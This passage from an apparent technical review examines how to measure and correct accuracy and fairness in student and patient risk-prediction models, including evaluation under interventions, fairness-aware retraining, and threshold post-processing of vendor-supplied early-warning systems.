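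Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, describe the same obstacle in hospitals, which often offer follow-up care to every patient whose score passes a fixed threshold. A hospital could pause the care to collect data unaffected by it, but might have to send the staff home. A randomized trial avoids this because it can provide the same amount of care while assigning it by chance. Evaluators then usually measure the model's accuracy on the untreated group alone, which gives an unbiased estimate but wastes the data from treated patients in a costly trial.

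Pooling the results of tutored and untutored students can lead a school to choose the worse model. Suppose a trial gives tutoring to a random half of students. A quarter of students have neither low grades nor many absences, a quarter have only low grades, a quarter have only many absences, and a quarter have both. Without tutoring, their failure rates are 10%, 40%, 50% and 80%, respectively. Tutoring removes the extra risk that comes with absences, so the rates become 10%, 40%, 10% and 40%. The school wants to choose between a model that ranks students by grades and one that ranks them by absences.

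| AUC | Grades model | Absences model |
|---|---|---|
| Untutored students | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Tutored students | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The absences model is better at finding students who will fail without help. The grades model scores better on average because the average includes tutored students, whose absences no longer predict failure.

Chen and colleagues derive the bias exactly. Let θ be a model's true AUC, q the share of students treated, and μ₀ and μ₁ the average failure rates without and with help. Rewritten for help that reduces failure, their result is

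expected average = θ + a(θ − 0.5) − bC,

where

a = q(μ₀ − μ₁)(1 − μ₀ − μ₁) / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)] and b = q / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)].

C is the covariance between a student's rank in the model's scores, from 0 to 1, and the amount by which help lowers that student's risk. C is high when the model ranks the students who benefit most near the top. In the example, a is 0.16 and b is 2.67, while C is 0 for the grades model and 0.05 for the absences model. The last term alone lowers the figure for the absences model by 0.13.

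Schools that compare models by the average will choose the wrong one when the winner's apparent lead is smaller than b times the amount by which the loser's C exceeds the winner's. This can therefore happen only when the rejected model is better at giving high ranks to the students who would benefit from help. These schools risk discarding the models that would let them use their tutors most effectively. If one group benefits more from tutoring, a model that ranks that group's students highly will also tend to look worse than it is.

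Nuisance parameter weighting keeps the treated group but changes how much each person counts as a failure or a pass. It calculates these weights in two ways and averages the results. The first method uses the untreated group to estimate everyone's risk without help. A tutored student with an estimated risk of 60% counts as 0.6 of a failure and 0.4 of a pass, whatever the student's actual result. The second starts from the actual result and adds back the estimated effect of the help. If tutoring lowered a student's risk by an estimated 20 percentage points and the student passed, the student counts as 0.2 of a failure and 0.8 of a pass. A similar student who failed counts as 1.2 failures and −0.2 of a pass, which is odd for an individual but gives the right totals.

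Chen and colleagues tested this on a trial of 1,518 patients discharged from Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, 58% of whom were assigned to get a follow-up phone call. They compared a new readmission model with an older index. To have an 80% chance of detecting the new model's improvement, the standard method needed more than 1,000 patients, simple averaging nearly 500 and the weighted method 200. Simple averaging did fairly well here, perhaps because the calls had little effect: 17.4% of the treatment group were readmitted, compared with 19.3% of the control group. On antibiotic resistance data, simple averaging ranked models less accurately than the standard method did.

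Auditors can use the same weights to calculate recall or false-flag rates for each group. But the accuracy of the results depends on the estimates of risk and benefit, which are least reliable for small groups. The method also needs a trial that randomizes individual students, which few schools have run.

### When nobody recorded who was helped

An auditor can still draw some conclusions without a record of help. Flag rates do not depend on outcomes, so the auditor can report what share of each group the model flagged. Recorded failures also put limits on true recall, provided that help never causes a failure and unflagged students received none. In group A, 40 of the 110 flagged students failed despite the tutoring, so between 40 and 110 would have failed without it. With 80 failures among unflagged students, true recall is between 40/120 and 110/190, or 33% and 58%. For group B, the range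 is 47% to 60%. The ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot tell which group has higher true recall and should not report the 33% and 47% as a disparity.

Results from before the programme, if the college has them, can narrow these ranges. The college can use them to estimate each current student's risk of failing without help, then combine those estimates with the current flags to calculate recall. This requires no information about who was tutored, but it assumes that a student with a given record is as likely to fail without help now as before. A change in tests or in the meaning of an absence would undermine that assumption.

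Old results can also show whether help reached students in need, if someone counted how many students in each group received it. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, give the example of 100 patients, 90 of whom would die untreated. If doctors treat 50, at least 40 must be among the 90, however the doctors choose. Suppose the college's tutoring centre tutored 70 flagged students from A and 25 from B. Old results suggest that 30 flagged students in each group would have passed anyway. Tutoring therefore reached between 40 and 70 of A's 160 students in need (25% to 44%) and between 0 and 25 of B's 120 (0% to 21%). These ranges do not overlap, so the college reached a larger share in A, whatever unrecorded reasons staff had for choosing students.

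Byun and colleagues use individual treatment records to get tighter limits. They found a racial inequity in who received the Covid-19 drug Paxlovid that unrecorded factors could not explain, even if those factors mattered as much as important recorded ones.

It is risky to assume that help never harms, since one group of students in the dropout-prevention trial did worse after the programme tried to recruit them. This assumption matters even more when a school wants to know whether it reaches the students who would pass only with help. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, show that a school cannot learn this even from a randomized trial without further assumptions. If 40% of students fail without tutoring and 30% fail with it, tutoring may have kept 10% from failing and harmed none, or kept 25% from failing and caused 15% to fail. A school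 gets a single answer if it assumes no harm, and a range if it allows for limited harm. In data on about 7,950 French job-seekers, Kallus and Zhou found that choosing people by their estimated benefit from job training could favour the young. Older people who would benefit were up to 10 percentage points less likely to be chosen.

An auditor might also want to know whether the flags changed students' results. Comparing flagged with unflagged students cannot show this, because the model flags students who were already more likely to fail. The regression discontinuity that Perdomo and colleagues used in Wisconsin can show it, at least for students near the cut-off. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) notes that this method estimates the effect of being assigned help, not of receiving it.

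The more direct test is to assign some flags at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many people this takes. If p₀ and p₁ are the failure rates without and with a flag, the minimum number in each group at the usual 5% significance level is

N = 3.84 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²].

Detecting that a flag lowers failure from 40% to 30% takes about 175 flagged students and as many unflagged ones, and detecting a drop from 40% to 38% takes about 4,570 of each. Even then, the test would miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many students. The college flags 200 students a year, so it would need more than 20 years to flag 4,570, and longer still to find out whether the effect differs between A and B.

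## Fairness-aware retraining and what it costs

A school whose audit shows a gap between groups can try to close it the next time it trains the model. Fairness-aware retraining changes how much weight each student's record gets, what the training optimizes, or which information the model can use. On student data, these methods have narrowed some gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but narrowed others only by making the predictions nearly useless. The retrained model also learns from recorded outcomes, so if earlier help has changed those outcomes, the model can meet its fairness target and still misjudge who needs help.

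### How the methods change training

Reweighting makes some records count more than others. In the standard version, a student in group g with outcome y gets the weight

P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

The numerator is the share of students who would have a given combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. At the invented college from the audit examples, 160 of 400 students in group A and 120 of 600 in group B would fail, which is 28% of all students. Failures in A get a weight of 0.4 × 0.28 / 0.16 = 0.7, and failures in B get 1.4. Passes get 1.2 in A and 0.9 in B. After weighting, the failure rate is 28% in each group.

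These weights can reverse a correct ranking. If the features reveal each student's group, a student in A with a true risk of 60% gets a score of 47%, and a student in B with a true risk of 40% gets 51%. The college would then offer the student in B a place first.

Resampling copies or deletes records instead of weighting them. A developer can use it to equalise the sizes of the groups, their failure rates or both. A variant called SMOTE adds artificial records whose features lie between those of real students.

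A fairness penalty changes the goal. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average error, or loss, L(θ). With a penalty, it minimises

L(θ) + ρP(θ),

where P measures the unfairness and ρ sets how much it matters. Suppose two equally large groups have failure rates of 60% and 40%, the model gives everyone their group's average score, L is the squared error, and P is the squared gap between the two scores. The gap that remains is 20 / (1 + 4ρ) percentage points. With ρ = 0.25, the scores are 55% and 45%, and with ρ = 1 they are 52% and 48%. Some developers set a hard limit on the gap instead.

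Adversarial training adds a second model, the adversary, which is trained to predict each student's group from the first model's scores or internal calculations. The first model minimises its own loss minus a multiple of the adversary's loss, which penalises it when the adversary predicts group accurately.

The remaining methods remove information about the group. The simplest deletes the group column. Another, the disparate impact remover, adjusts the other features until they have the same distribution in each group. If the median student misses 12% of school days in group A and 6% in group B, the adjustment makes the two medians equal. In the data that Gándara and colleagues used, this method altered features such as native language and family composition. In a neural network, a developer can erase the pattern of internal values that separates the groups.

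| Method | What it equalises | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Failure rates in the weighted training data | Features, and the finished model's error rates |
| Resampling by group size | Number of records per group | Each group's failure rate |
| Penalty | The quantity in the penalty, usually only in part | Other fairness metrics |
| Adversarial training | Whatever the adversary could use to identify the group | Differences that the adversary fails to detect |
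| Deleting the group column | Nothing directly | Proxies for the group |
| Repairing features | The distribution of each repaired feature | Patterns across several features |
| Erasing internal values | Average internal values | Other inputs to the prediction |

### Results on student data

Gándara and colleagues tried four methods on their national survey data. The methods could compare only two groups, so the researchers put white and Asian students in one group and Black, Hispanic and multiracial students in the other. Reweighting hardly narrowed the gaps, which suggests that a shortage of successful Black and Hispanic students in the training data was not a main cause. Repairing features helped more, especially for Black students.

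Exponentiated gradient reduction was the most effective method. It repeatedly reweights the records and refits the model to meet a fairness constraint. It reduced all four measures of disparity but eliminated none, and it removed more of the unwanted flags on Hispanic graduates than on Black graduates. These three methods reduced accuracy by only 1% to 2%.

The fourth method, which trains a second model to correct the first, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. This is surprising, because a fairness rule normally limits how well a model can fit the data. The corrected model also missed fewer of the white students who left without a degree, which would help a support programme because the original model missed most of them.

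Balancing the data can also widen a gap between groups. In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) studied 215 students taking Advanced Placement Statistics, a college-level course, at seven high schools in Indiana. Students counted as at risk if they scored below 3 out of 5 on the final exam. After the first assignment, four models identified, on average, only 32% of the at-risk students. The researchers then copied the records of students who were neither white nor Asian until that group was as large as the group of white and Asian students. This improved accuracy, recall and precision, but at every stage of the course it widened the gap between the two groups in the share of students flagged as at risk. Gaps in recall and precision did not change significantly. Removing race from the balanced data made little further difference to accuracy.

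This study is too small to settle much. Only about 25 students belonged to the smaller group, and a quarter of the data was set aside for testing. That would put about six of them in the test set, so flagging one more student could raise the group's flag rate by about 17 percentage points. The significance tests compared four models fitted to the same students, so they reveal little about how the results would vary with other students. Cheng and colleagues also appear to have balanced the data before setting aside the test records. If so, copies of the same student's record could be in both the training and test sets, which would exaggerate the improvement in performance.

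In *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025) used far more data, with 25,690 Open University students and nine features. Before any correction, the AUC was 0.833 for logistic regression and 0.843 for a more complex model. They applied reweighting, deletion of the demographic attribute and feature repair separately for gender, age, disability and neighbourhood deprivation. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on passing students and its accuracy on failing students, stayed near 0.78 for most methods, and the best method for each attribute brought the groups' error rates closer together. The uncorrected results imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.745, so the paper's figures do not quite match, but neither figure suggests a large loss of accuracy.

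Strong features may explain why improving fairness reduced accuracy so little here. The model used each student's average assessment score and total clicks on course materials, which leave little for demographic data to add. An early warning system would have only part of that information when it had to flag students.

With weaker data, results can vary widely. In *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* (2026), Lin and Stinar tried four methods of reducing gender gaps in four small datasets. The table shows the AUC of a random forest and the gap in flag rates between men and women for two of those methods.

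| Course data (students) | Original | Reweighted | Repaired features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (714) | 0.63, 5 points | 0.70, 6 points | 0.89, 4 points |
| Portuguese (649) | 0.63, 9 points | 0.63, 1 point | 0.55, 7 points |
| Mathematics (395) | 0.58, 27 points | 0.61, 4 points | 0.44, 2 points |
| University grades (145) | 0.77, 3 points | 0.60, 4 points | 0.79, 5 points |

In the mathematics data, repairing the features almost closed the gap, but the model's AUC was 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Reweighting narrowed the gap nearly as much and kept the model slightly better than chance. In the smallest dataset, reweighting greatly reduced the AUC without narrowing the gap. In the physics data, the rise in AUC from 0.63 to 0.89 after repair is hard to believe, because blurring the features should not add so much information.

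Lin and Stinar also measured how far each method shifted the distribution of the features and found no relationship between the size of the shift and the gain in fairness. A school therefore can't tell from the size of a change to its data whether the change will do harm or improve fairness.

### Why fairness can be cheap near the cut-off

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that making models fairer led to a negligible loss of accuracy in several policy settings, although researchers often assume a trade-off. This held whatever the number of places or the relative size of the groups. The settings included the Salvadoran dropout programme described earlier and a Kansas county that could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going to jail.

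In Kansas, the original models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. In an earlier version of the study, Rodolfa and colleagues closed the gap there between white and non-white people. Precision among the 500 people selected fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models tried in one test period.

However, Rodolfa and colleagues used post-processing, which kept each model as it was and set a different cut-off for each group, so their result does not show that changing the training would sacrifice little precision. Lamba and colleagues compared the two approaches in the same settings, including one with records of 801,242 students from El Salvador. In the El Salvador data, deleting the feature for being much older than one's classmates narrowed the gap in recall somewhat but moderately reduced precision. In the Kansas data, deleting race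 made the model slightly less fair on average. Resampling and constrained training also gave inconsistent results. Only methods with separate cut-offs removed the gaps in every setting without an appreciable loss of precision.

Separate cut-offs lose few correct flags when the people who swap places have similar risks. This is why equalising recall among the invented college's top 100 students reduced its correct flags only from 80 to 77. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in programmes with more places, where closing the gap may require a bigger change to the list.

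### The price of equal average predictions

Two groups can have equal recall and still differ in risk, but some fairness methods remove that difference from the predictions. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) studies models that must predict the same average result for two groups. If one group is actually behind, such a model will on average underestimate that group's risk and overestimate the other's. Tutoring software that offers help when predicted success is low would then offer less help to the group that needs it more.

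They give the smallest possible cost of removing the gap. Let p_A and p_B be the groups' shares of all students, Δ the gap in average predictions of the best possible model, and R² the share of the variation in group membership that students' records explain. A model that cannot use the group label directly must accept an extra mean squared error of at least

p_A × p_B × Δ² / R².

Halving the gap causes only a quarter of the loss that removing it would. The formula is a special case of earlier results in statistics, and Hounzinhin and colleagues add a way to estimate the loss before anyone uses the correction.

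The invented college's calibrated scores show how the correction affects individual students. Suppose the four score levels contain everything the model can learn from the records. The gap Δ is 0.2 and R² is 0.81, so the smallest possible increase in mean squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2² / 0.81 = 0.012, from 0.151 to 0.163. The correction with this increase gives the following scores.

| Students | True risk | Score after correction |
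|---|---|---|
| 70 in A, 30 in B | 80% | 73% |
| 40 in A, 60 in B | 60% | 60% |
| 290 in A | 28% | 13% |
| 510 in B | 12% | 22% |

The average score is now 28% in both groups. With 200 places, the college would flag the same students as before, so no student would lose a place because of the correction. But if the college gained 100 places, it would give them to students in B with a 12% risk instead of students in A with a 28% risk. About 12 of the new places would go to students who would fail, instead of 28.

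This helps to explain why studies differ on how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. An error measure that covers every student includes any loss of accuracy far below the cut-off, which precision on a short list leaves out. The studies also have different fairness goals. Closing a gap in recall may take only a few swaps near the cut-off, but equalising the groups' average scores requires changes throughout the ranking when their needs differ.

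The loss in predictive performance also depends on whether the information that identifies the group also predicts failure. In the Open University data, the gaps in predicted scores by gender and by disability were similar (0.024 and 0.029), but removing the disability gap caused a loss about eight times as large. Although disability was very hard to predict from the students' records, the little information they contained about it overlapped heavily with the information that predicted failure.

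Hounzinhin and colleagues tested several methods on answers to mathematics questions from Eedi, a British learning platform. They compared pupils eligible for extra financial support with other pupils. A neural network predicted whether each pupil would answer the next question correctly, with an AUC of 0.719. Eligibility was not an input to the network, and even before any correction, the gap it predicted in correct answers was only 58% of the actual gap. The table shows the loss of accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.

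| Method | Predicted gap that remained | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the group from internal values | 61% | 0.008 |
| Erasing it separately for each skill | 43% | 0.010 |
| Training with a penalty | 3% | 0.022 |
| Correcting the final predictions | 3% | 0.021 |

Erasing the internal values lowered the AUC only slightly because it removed little of the gap. The network also used the skill that the next question tested, and the groups tended to practise different skills. The two methods that nearly removed the gap lowered the AUC by 0.096 and 0.077, which are large drops for a model that started at 0.719. With longer records of each pupil's work, the network predicted better and captured more of the real gap, and removing the gap reduced accuracy more.

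Hounzinhin and colleagues divide the data into three parts to estimate the cost of the correction in advance. On the first part, a developer fits the model and a second model that predicts group membership. The developer then estimates the cost on the second part and applies the correction to the third to check the estimate. On Eedi, they repeated this with five different divisions of the classes. They estimated costs of 0.018 to 0.023 and measured costs of 0.017 to 0.027, although the uncertainty around each estimate was at least as large as the estimate. The correction removed most of the gap in new classes in four of the five trials.

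In data from ASSISTments, an American homework platform, the groups were schools with higher and lower results. The method gave no estimate for new schools because it could not detect a reliable group signal. In one of these trials, applying the correction anyway raised the Brier score, a measure of prediction error, by 0.26, enough to make the predictions useless.

### Putting fairness into the decision

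Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend keeping predictions accurate for each group and applying fairness rules to the decision about who gets help. A school would first estimate risk, then decide how much help each group should receive and set a floor below which neither group's average achievement may fall as a result. The floor prevents what philosophers call levelling down, where a gap narrows only because the better-off group does worse.

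They tested this in simulated tutoring sessions with two groups of 75 students, one of which learned less from the same help. When the software's only objective was to raise average knowledge, it left that group far behind, even with an exact model of how students learned. Removing group information made no difference to final knowledge if the total amount of help stayed the same, except that all the learned models did badly when the groups differed most. When the objective also penalised a separate measure of disadvantage, removing group information lowered average knowledge and widened the knowledge gap from 0.29 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

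When the software was instead set to narrow the knowledge gap, with floors for both groups, it reduced the gap by 0.10 to 0.18 without harming either group. This took 9% to 14% more help. Without the floors, it lowered the knowledge of the group that was ahead. Simply giving extra help to the group that was behind worked about as well as using the floors, and better when the groups differed most.

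The recommendation is sensible for a school that can add places, but the evidence comes from one simulator that the researchers built. They also prove that if help works equally well for both groups and the total amount of help stays fixed, moving help from one to the other cannot narrow the next predicted gap without making one group worse off. Schools with no spare places would have to accept that loss or leave the gap. A group-based decision rule also needs group labels, which may be missing or wrong. Eedi, for example, recorded eligibility for only 29% of pupils.

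The argument also depends on the recorded gap being real. If teachers grade one group more harshly for the same work, accurate predictions of its grades will overstate its need, and narrowing the predicted gap might improve the scores. A developer would need other evidence, such as anonymously marked work, to know how much to narrow it.

### When fairness rules stop retraining from settling

So far, each method has been applied to one fixed dataset. Under repeated retraining, a fairness rule changes the model, the model changes the next dataset, and the rule is then applied to that dataset. Jin and colleagues, in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, show that common fairness rules can stop this process from reaching a stable model, although a stable model reached without them can be badly unfair.

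In their example of a shrinking group, everyone in group A has the value 1 and everyone in group B has the value 0. Group A starts with 70% of users. The model predicts a single number for everyone, and 0.7 gives the lowest average squared error. The squared error is 0.09 for A and 0.49 for B. People leave when the system serves them badly, so A's share rises by a tenth of the difference between the two errors, to 74%. The model then moves to 0.74, B's error grows, and more of B leaves. The model stops changing only when everyone who remains is in A. This could happen in an optional online course that keeps records only of active students. A public school is less exposed to this problem because it records results for all its students.

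In the example of unequal accuracy, the groups are fixed and each student has a score between 0 and 1. Students whose original score is at least 0.5 will succeed. Students can then raise their scores without changing their chances of success, for example through test coaching, and those in group A can raise theirs much more than those in group B. The model's threshold then rises until it settles at 0.625, where the model classifies everyone in A correctly but only 88% of B. The other 12% of B would succeed, but the model predicts that they will fail because they could not raise their scores enough.

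A natural remedy is to penalise differences between the groups' errors. But the proof that retraining settles requires the loss to curve upwards everywhere, like the inside of a bowl, and this penalty can break that condition. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the combined loss has a second derivative of

16.2θ² − 32.4θ + 15.8,

which is −0.4 at θ = 1. The loss therefore curves downwards there, and the guarantee no longer applies.

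Another standard method, distributionally robust optimisation, gives extra weight to the group with the larger error. Suppose the correct prediction is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and a prediction of 0.2 makes A 60% of the population. B has the larger error, so the method gives B a weight of 60% and the prediction moves to −0.2. B then becomes the majority, so A gets the extra weight and the prediction returns to 0.2, and the cycle repeats forever. The places in the earlier school example alternated for a different reason, but staff would see the same instability.

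Jin and colleagues propose penalising the square of each group's loss instead of the difference between losses:

L(θ) + ρ Σ p_g L_g(θ)²,

where L_g is the average loss in group g and p_g is the group's share of the population. Squaring makes a large loss count disproportionately, so the worse-served group gets more attention. It also preserves the bowl shape if the original loss has it. When group labels are missing, the developer can square each person's loss instead. A third version reweights the groups by their losses in the previous round.

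A stronger penalty still makes stability harder to guarantee. As before, ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. Suppose the curvature measures γ and β are equal and the largest possible loss is 1. In Jin and colleagues' framework, where the data also depend on their own past, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to settle if ε is below 1/2. This limit falls to 1/4 with the squared penalty and ρ = 1, and to 1/3 with the reweighting version.

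Tests of the three versions used simulated data, credit records and images of handwritten digits, with artificial responses to the model added each time. All three versions reduced the gap in losses, and stronger penalties generally reduced it more. Some runs were unstable with a neural network, which does not meet the conditions of the proof. None of the data came from students, so the results support the mathematics but do not show how much a model would change a school's records.

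### Labels that past help has changed

A stable and fair model can still learn the wrong quantity, because all these methods compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which reflect any help students received. In the earlier example, a school's 100 places switched between two groups of 100 students. After A has had all the places for a year, the failure rates in the training data are 30% for A and 40% for B, although 60% of A would fail without help. The table shows what happens the next year if group membership is the model's only feature and help again halves the risk.

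| Training method | Scores (A / B) | Places (A / B) | Failures (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retraining | 30% / 40% | 0 / 100 | 60 / 20 |
| Penalty on squared group losses | 30% / 40% | 0 / 100 | 60 / 20 |
| Reweighting | 35% / 35% | 50 / 50 | 45 / 30 |
| Correct risk without help | 60% / 40% | 100 / 0 | 30 / 40 |

The squared penalty has no effect because scores of 30% and 40% already give each group its lowest possible loss. Reweighting makes the recorded failure rates equal, so the school has to divide the places by lottery. Deleting the group column or training against an adversary would do the same here. The even split prevents five more failures than naive retraining, but only because equal scores happen to be closer to the truth than reversed ones. With scores based on the risk without help, the school would prevent another five.

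A penalty on differences in recall would not solve the problem either. Recorded recall looks too low in the group where tutoring has worked best, so the penalty would push the model to flag more students in that group. To correct the scores, the school needs labels that estimate what would have happened without help. Reweighting records or hiding students' group membership does not provide those labels.

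If this school reweighted its data every year, it would keep dividing the places evenly. The recorded failure rates would stay at 45% and 30%, and everyone's score would stay at 37.5%. An auditor would find equal flag rates each year, even though students in A would still be one and a half times as likely as students in B to fail without help.

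## Changing scores and thresholds when the model cannot be retrained

A college that buys its early warning system usually cannot reweight the training data or add a fairness penalty, because the vendor controls the training. It can still use post-processing, which changes a finished model's scores, thresholds or flags. Setting separate thresholds for different groups can remove gaps in recall with little loss in performance. But a badly chosen rule can fail to flag hundreds of struggling students to their advisers, and a rule that uses race may be illegal.

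### What the vendor controls

In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey and colleagues describe two kinds of product that colleges buy. Some colleges buy a complete platform, such as EAB Navigate360 or Civitas Learning, and have no part in building the model. Others use automated software, such as DataRobot or H2O.ai, which prepares the data and selects an algorithm. Data scientists at one Ontario college said they could see little of this automated processing and could not adjust the algorithms the software selected. They could improve the model only by adding features.

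Money is one reason colleges don't build their own systems. The public share of Ontario colleges' funding fell from 54% to 32% over about a decade, and data scientists are expensive. Vendor contracts generally bar colleges from inspecting or changing a model's training procedure and parameters. A college can alter the data it sends, but it cannot predict how a model it has never seen will respond. It does reliably receive the model's output, usually a score for each student. Most post-processing methods need only this output, students' group membership and their later outcomes, which the college also has.

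### Three ways to change the flags

A college that uses group-specific thresholds flags students above a different score in each group. To equalize recall, it takes an earlier cohort with known results, then lowers the threshold for the group with lower recall and raises it for the other until their recall matches and the number of students flagged fits the available places. Lamba and colleagues then carry forward each group's number of places instead of its threshold, because scores drift from year to year and a fixed threshold could flag too many or too few students. The invented college used this method to give 55 of its 100 places to group A and 45 to group B.

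Relabelling near the cut-off, also called reject option classification, changes only the flags of students whose scores are close to the threshold, where the model is least certain. Within that band, everyone in one group gets a flag and no one else does. This can be a blunt tool. For example, the invented college's 200-place list includes 40 students in A and 60 in B with a risk of exactly 60%. Relabelling that band in favour of A would change nothing for A, whose students in the band already have flags, but would cut B's recall from 50% to 20%.

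Selective flipping reverses individual predictions. One version, modification with bias scores, gives each student the value

± [P(group 0 | s) − P(group 1 | s)] / (2|s − 0.5|),

where s is the student's predicted risk and the sign is plus for unflagged students and minus for flagged ones. The method reverses the prediction if the value is above a chosen limit. Suppose that 70% of students with either of two scores belong to group 1. A flagged student with a 55% risk gets 0.4/0.1 = 4, and one with a 70% risk gets 0.4/0.4 = 1. With a limit of 2, only the first student loses the flag.

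### Six methods on one college's records

McConvey and colleagues tested six methods on the records of 168,550 students at an Ontario college, collected between 2008 and 2023. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as if it could not be changed. It used 46 features available at enrolment, such as high school grades, programme, first language and age. Students counted as successes if they completed the programme in the allowed time and as failures otherwise, even if they transferred to another college. The researchers used half of the records to train the model, a quarter to calibrate its scores and set up the six methods, and the remaining 42,138 for testing. The model's AUC was 0.860 before calibration and 0.863 after.

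The table below shows the calibrated model before any fairness correction. The missed students are the researchers' false positives.

| | Flagged | Missed, of those who did not complete | Wrongly flagged, of those who completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| International | 8% | 56% | 2% |
| Men | 23% | 41% | 7% |
| Women | 12% | 56% | 3% |
| Under 25 | 21% | 43% | 6% |
| Over 35 | 9% | 67% | 3% |

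These gaps could appear even if the scores were accurate, because a single threshold tends to miss more of the struggling students in a group with a lower base rate. The published rates imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not complete. Even so, an international student heading for failure was less likely to hear from an adviser than a domestic student in the same position.

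Calibration had roughly tripled this gap, from 4 points to 12 or 13, though McConvey and colleagues call the change slight. Before calibration, the model missed 41% of the international students who did not complete and 37% of the domestic ones. Much of the rise in missed students occurred because the calibrated scores put fewer people above the threshold, about 7,400 instead of 9,800. A college with room for 9,800 could have lowered the threshold.

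The next table shows what each method did when the aim was to make results for domestic and international students more equal.

| Method | Flagged (domestic / international) | Missed (domestic / international) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated scores, no correction | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
| One retuned threshold for everyone | 21% / 8% | 50% / 56% |
| A separate recalibration for each group | 24% / 8% | 44% / 56% |
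| Relabelling near the cut-off | 29% / 8% | 38% / 58% |
| Flipping by bias score | 24% / 9% | 44% / 55% |
| Overrides from a surrogate model | 24% / 4% | 44% / 77% |
| Equal flag rates of about half | 53% / 56% | 16% / 9% |

The separate recalibrations changed nothing, because the scores were already calibrated for each of these groups. The researchers had also planned to test a seventh method, proposed by others, for adjusting finished scores. It handles only two groups at a time, and a single comparison of domestic and international students would have taken months of computing and more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

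### Corrections that went to the wrong group

The surrogate method needs more data than the others. The college trains a second model on its own records and uses it to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to a different group. It then overrides predictions that look biased against the disadvantaged group. The researchers defined the disadvantaged group as the smaller one and treated a prediction of success as favourable to it. International students were the smaller group, so the method changed 706 of their predictions to success, which removed those students' flags. It changed no domestic student's prediction. The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 did not complete. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 random starting points, and it changed only international students' predictions every time.

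Relabelling near the cut-off rested on the same assumption and widened the gap in missed students from about 12 points to 20. It did less harm overall because it flagged more domestic students near the cut-off. By the same arithmetic, the list included about 400 more students who did not complete, but it needed about 950 more places.

McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged because the model predicted success for more of them. In a support programme, a prediction of success is an advantage only for students who will succeed. Students wrongly predicted to succeed are not offered help. A college therefore has to decide whether being flagged for support is a benefit or a burden before it can tell which group a correction should favour.

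The researchers then reran both methods with a different rule, which treated the group with the higher flag rate as disadvantaged. Relabelling now removed flags from domestic students near the cut-off and gave them to international students. The share of missed students fell from 56% to 46% among international students and rose from 44% to 50% among domestic ones. This closed most of the gap, but the list also became about 300 names shorter. The surrogate method changed no predictions, because its other steps also relied on the assumption that the group in need of correction was the smaller one. Better settings can therefore make one method work while another still has no effect, and a college that sees only the adjusted flags might not be able to tell which has happened.

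### Fairness theatre

McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the metrics on a college's dashboard look fairer while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The term does not imply deliberate deception, and it excludes methods that leave the flags almost unchanged.

Their main example applies the flipping method to gender. They required the groups' false-flag rates to be within 5 points of each other, a requirement that flagging no one would meet perfectly. The method met it by removing 4,842 of about 7,450 flags. Only 0.2% of successful women and 0.5% of successful men were still wrongly flagged, but the share of struggling students who were missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

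The set-up probably explains much of this failure. Men and women were already within 5 points of each other. The group outside the limit was "unknown gender", which combines non-binary students with those whose gender was not recorded. It had 42 members in the test data, and 6 of the 18 who completed their programmes had been wrongly flagged, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 57%. This version of the method also guessed gender from the risk score alone, so it could meet the limit only by changing flags for everyone with certain scores, whatever their gender. For residency, the method flagged every student when the 5-point limit was strictly enforced, and the researchers had to relax the limit to 10 points.

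Equalizing flag rates had the opposite effect. The model missed few struggling students but wrongly flagged 37% of successful domestic students and 50% of successful international ones. The researchers had chosen to flag half of each group. At that rate, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students in the first weeks of term. Advisers can typically reach 8% to 25% of students. A target of 18%, roughly the current overall flag rate, would have kept the list at its present length. It would still have moved places from domestic to international students, although domestic students were twice as likely not to complete.

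The study covers one college, and nobody has checked whether the replica's predictions match the vendor's. Several methods were simplified versions of published ones, and none handled more than one characteristic at a time. The data did not include race or disability. The college had run support programmes without recording who took part, so past help may have distorted the miss rates. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to other colleges, but any college could make the same mistake of assuming that a small group is a disadvantaged one.

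### Where separate thresholds work

None of the six methods used a separate threshold for each group to equalize recall while keeping the number of places fixed. That approach worked for Lamba and colleagues in all four of their policy problems, where the recall gaps had been 30% to 100%. They set the division of places using one period's data and tested it on a later period, as a college would have to do.

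They also applied separate thresholds to models that had already been through fairness-aware training. The thresholds made the results fairer, but the combination was no more accurate than thresholds alone. This suggests that colleges that depend on a vendor lose little by being unable to change the training.

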